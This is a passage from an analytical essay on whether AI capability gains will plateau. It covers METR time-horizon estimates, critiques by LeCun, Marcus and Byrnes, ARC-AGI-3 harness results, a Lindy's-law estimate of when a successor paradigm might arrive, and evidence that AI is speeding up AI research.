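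METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can estimate an upper limit for an agent only if it has tasks that the agent usually fails. Its older suite had 19 software-engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, the estimate depended heavily on individual tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an early estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. From May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

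This uncertainty can hide a slowdown as well as continued progress. Lee wrote in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Adding more long tasks reduces the uncertainty. METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

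Even longer tasks are expensive to create. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

Cotra also suggests that time horizons may become a poor guide to which projects agents can finish. An hour of debugging is hard to split between two people, but a team can usually divide a month-long project into parts. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might organise others and make progress on projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months, but thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

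Models still have plenty of room to improve on some tests outside METR's software suite. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that performance is low, but one round of testing can't show whether it has stopped rising.

Data from real work are better evidence of the rate of progress. Naam finds that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a plateau. But if such measures stayed flat for several years at several companies, despite much more computation and continued work on the methods, neither a shortage of hard tasks nor the cost of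 scaling would explain the plateau.

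## Which capabilities are said to need a new paradigm, and how soon one could arrive

Agents could keep improving on measured tasks without ever acquiring certain abilities. The last premise of the historical argument is that the abilities they still lack are among these. To defend it, a critic has to name an obstacle and explain why more computation and data wouldn't remove it. This can be done for one-layer transformers, which cannot form induction heads. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Steven Byrnes have each proposed an obstacle specific enough to compare with results from 2026.

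### Predicting what an action will do

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun told a conference in July 2026 that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model.

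Much of what the child sees never gets into text, because hardly anyone writes down that a cup falls when you push it off a table. Video contains this information, but a model that has to predict every pixel wastes capacity on unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. LeCun wants to build world models, which predict only an abstract summary of each possible action's outcome, so that an agent can compare the outcomes and choose. He has raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that works on them.

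The strongest form of the claim is that a model trained mainly on text, however large, will not reliably predict physical consequences in unfamiliar situations. A robot controlled by a language model, with no separately trained world model, could refute this by doing chores in kitchens it had never seen about as reliably as a person.

One earlier version of the claim turned out to be wrong. In a 2022 podcast interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, language models were correctly answering that it does. The comparison in bytes is also weaker than it looks, since blind children learn how objects behave.

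The evidence on physical tasks is thin, but it supports LeCun. In January 2026, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, while the best agents had a horizon of nearly five hours on software tasks. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because of poor perception. These figures are almost a year old, and software horizons have grown more than fivefold since.

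Poor perception only weakly supports LeCun's explanation, because misreading a picture is a different failure from mispredicting what will happen next. Better visual training data might fix the misreading without a world model.

### Finding a rule and applying it reliably

Marcus objects that neural networks learn correlations among examples instead of rules that hold for any input. A network may therefore do well on cases like those it has seen but fail unpredictably on others. Marcus expects a solution to combine deep learning with explicit operations on symbols, like those in an ordinary computer program.

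Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, gave the example of Grok 3, for which the developer used 15 times as much computation as for Grok 2. The model still made errors in basic mathematics and spelling, and could not label the main parts of a bicycle. To refute the claim about abstraction, a model would have to work out the rules of unfamiliar tasks from limited experience and then apply them to harder cases.

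ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games released in March 2026, comes close to such a test. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. Astra represented each game as a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

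The score depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. The table gives the score and the total cost of the run at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
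| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

More reasoning raised the standard score by 24 points and lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer actions to finish a game. With the adapter, the model performed almost perfectly at every level shown.

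Other companies' models and older ones show the same sensitivity. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol, and NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with its own agent system. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) treats this sensitivity as a reason to discount the headline figure. It is a good reason not to credit the whole gain to scale, but an adapter that only returns the model's own earlier reasoning to it contains no knowledge of the games, so the ability to find the rules must be in the model.

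Smaller systems have also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in an annual contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked entry in which several agents wrote and tested programs to turn each puzzle's input into its output. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, none of which was decisive on its own.

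Marcus can reply that a model that writes and runs programs is already a hybrid of a neural network and symbols, as he argued in 2025 about models that use code interpreters. That description is reasonable, but if a language model with a programming tool is the hybrid he asked for, developers have already built it, and the missing ability no longer has to wait for a successor paradigm.

The complaint about reliability has held up better. Naam estimates that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmark trends imply. But Naam attributes this gap to the messiness of real work, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models fail to learn rules.

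### Judgement without quick feedback

Marcus also argued that longer reasoning would help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified data. The mechanism is plausible because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and no program can promptly check whether a research direction was worth choosing. The strong claim is that models will therefore stay poor at such judgements however much developers scale them. That claim would be wrong if experts rated models' choices as highly as those of experienced colleagues, without knowing who had made them.

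Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November 2026 update. As described above, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to use.

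So Marcus was right that this would be harder, but the improvement over a year is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier. Skills learned on checkable tasks may partly carry over, and developers can use human ratings as a slower and more expensive reward. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish, so the disagreement is unlikely to be settled soon.

### Learning that lasts, and open-ended invention

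The claim by Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, may be the most precise of the three. A person's brain changes with experience, so someone who has done a job for a year has skills they lacked at the start. Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters before releasing it. The model can still use what is in its context and write notes, but neither changes its parameters.

Imitation doesn't obviously solve this. A model trained to imitate someone learning chess would have to reproduce the effects of ten years of practice, without changing its parameters, to match that person's play after those ten years. Readers discussing Byrnes's argument on Astral Codex Ten take it to mean that developers cannot turn an imitation learner into a continual learner by adding reinforcement learning. One quotes Byrnes as believing that no change to the later stages of training could do it.

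A fair test would be to put an agent in an unfamiliar job for a year without help from its developers, then compare it with a fresh copy that has the same manuals. If the experienced agent had improved about as much as a person would, the claim would be false.

Nobody has published a result like that, but agents do learn over shorter periods. In Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 system, agents try a few actions at a time and record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which they can consult after their context fills up and restarts. Frieder did not train any parameters on the test games, and the system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in a run limited to nine hours. The claim that frozen models cannot learn while in use is therefore wrong for tasks lasting a few hours.

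Saving notes in files may not give an agent enough memory for a year's work. An agent can look up a fact it has written down, but a skilled worker also recognises thousands of situations without looking anything up. If the agent reread all its experience, it would run out of context, and to read only a selection, it would first have to know what was relevant. This argument is based on how the systems work, and none of the 2026 results counters it.

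Some of the blog's readers think the obstacle is mostly economic. Developers replace their models every few months, so a company that had trained its own copy would have to start again with each release. Another reader points out that slow learning would be nearly useless, because an agent that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in 5 to 10.

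Byrnes connects continual learning with open-ended invention, in which people develop new concepts and then build on them for years. Current models have already invented things in a more limited way.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. This conjecture, from the 1970s, concerns networks of points joined by lines. It holds that if a network stays connected no matter which single line is removed, one can choose loops that together run along every line exactly twice.

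Some of the blog's readers had argued that language models are bad at "hyperpolation", or extending a pattern in a direction the examples do not cover, and that scaling alone will not change this. The result on cycle double covers counts against the broadest version of this claim, since mathematicians had failed for decades to settle the conjecture. But it does not refute Byrnes's claim about founding and developing a new field with no outside check on which ideas are worth pursuing, because people had already stated the problem precisely and mathematicians can check a proof.

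### Alexander's estimate of the wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that even if one of these abilities requires a new paradigm, that paradigm need not be far off, though many people infer that it must be. He says one should first ask how different the new paradigm would have to be.

Alexander arranges the landmark discoveries as an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. Today's chatbots share a recent ancestor. The system LeCun wants would branch off after deep learning but before the transformer, and the one Marcus wants would combine deep learning with something from outside the tree.

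To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. One way to derive it is to assume that we are looking at a random moment in the paradigm's life. If the paradigm is a years old and a fraction f of its life has passed, its total life is a/f, and f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that a successor arrives within x years is then

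P = x / (a + x)

If P is 25%, then x = a/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula would give a 25% chance of a comparable successor within three years.

| Chance that a successor has arrived | As important as the transformer (9 years old) | As important as deep learning (16 years old) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
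| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

The three-year figure depends little on the formula's exact shape. If successors instead arrived at random at a constant rate, with a median wait of nine years, the chance of one arriving within three years would be 21%.

The choice of starting date matters much more, because people disagree about how to count paradigms. The rule gives a 25% chance of a new paradigm within eight months if the starting point is the reasoning models of 2024, but within almost 20 years if it is the multi-layer perceptron. Someone applying the rule in 1976 to the multi-layer perceptron, then also nine years old, would have estimated a 25% chance of a successor by 1979, but the next landmark on Alexander's list came in 2010. One long wait doesn't refute a 25% estimate, and the wait would be shorter if the list included the advances of the 1980s and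 1990s, such as the LSTM.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People are asking about the transformer's successor now because transformers are so successful, so the moment may be unusual. Alexander treats the estimate as an upper bound on the wait, since the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems can increasingly help them. For the bound to hold, this growth has to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding good ideas.

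A larger gap in the argument is that a successor as important as the transformer might not supply the missing ability. It could matter because it made models far cheaper, yet leave them unable to learn from a year on the job. If one successor in three would supply the ability, the chance of getting it from the next one within three years falls from 25% to about 8%. Critics who name a particular obstacle should therefore expect a longer wait than they would from Alexander's figure alone.

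### Whether a successor would start where scaling stops

Alexander also expects little delay once a successor exists. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, and developers now have the computing power. He thinks that if language models stopped improving, laboratories would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and progress would then resume from about the same level.

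This is more plausible for AI than for most technologies because a new paradigm could use the same general-purpose chips, whereas a factory built for propellers could not make jet engines. Some people, including those at LeCun's company, are also developing alternatives while scaling continues. But Alexander thinks the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling works, which would leave the alternatives less developed when they were needed.

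Past technologies took time to overtake the ones they replaced. The first official speed record set by a jet came fifteen years after Frank Whittle applied for his patent. Jets seem to start out faster than propeller planes only because they don't appear in the record until they have overtaken propeller planes.

A new kind of model could go through a similar period of development, even with plenty of chips. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, and little of that knowledge may apply to a very different design. If LeCun is right, the shortage would be of data about the effects of physical actions, which existing data centres do not contain. If Byrnes is right, the first continual learners might learn so slowly that customers would prefer a frozen model with good notes. Alexander's claim is most plausible if the successor learns from the same data on the same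 chips, as another language architecture would.

### AI systems as researchers

AI itself could shorten the search for a new paradigm. The best public evidence is METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

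That figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Lewis's warning that the units of such an index have no fixed meaning applies here too. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

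Cotra calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Capabilities depend on better methods and on training computation. If each had supplied half the earlier growth in capabilities, and computation kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computation for experiments. If progress on methods rises with the square root of each, a threefold increase from researchers' work alone requires nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra suggests a speedup of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

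More direct measurements exist only for narrower questions. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Opus 4.6 made in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his METR colleagues disagree.

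If research on successors were also going twice as fast, the next three years would contain six years of work at the old pace. Lindy's formula would then give 6/(9 + 6), or 40%, instead of 25%. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the result is 30% to 50%. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at a single company. Finding a new paradigm depends on choosing which directions to explore, and models are still weak at this. AI may therefore speed up work on improving language models much more than the search for their replacement. As long as the improvements keep working, developers will also have less reason to look for one.
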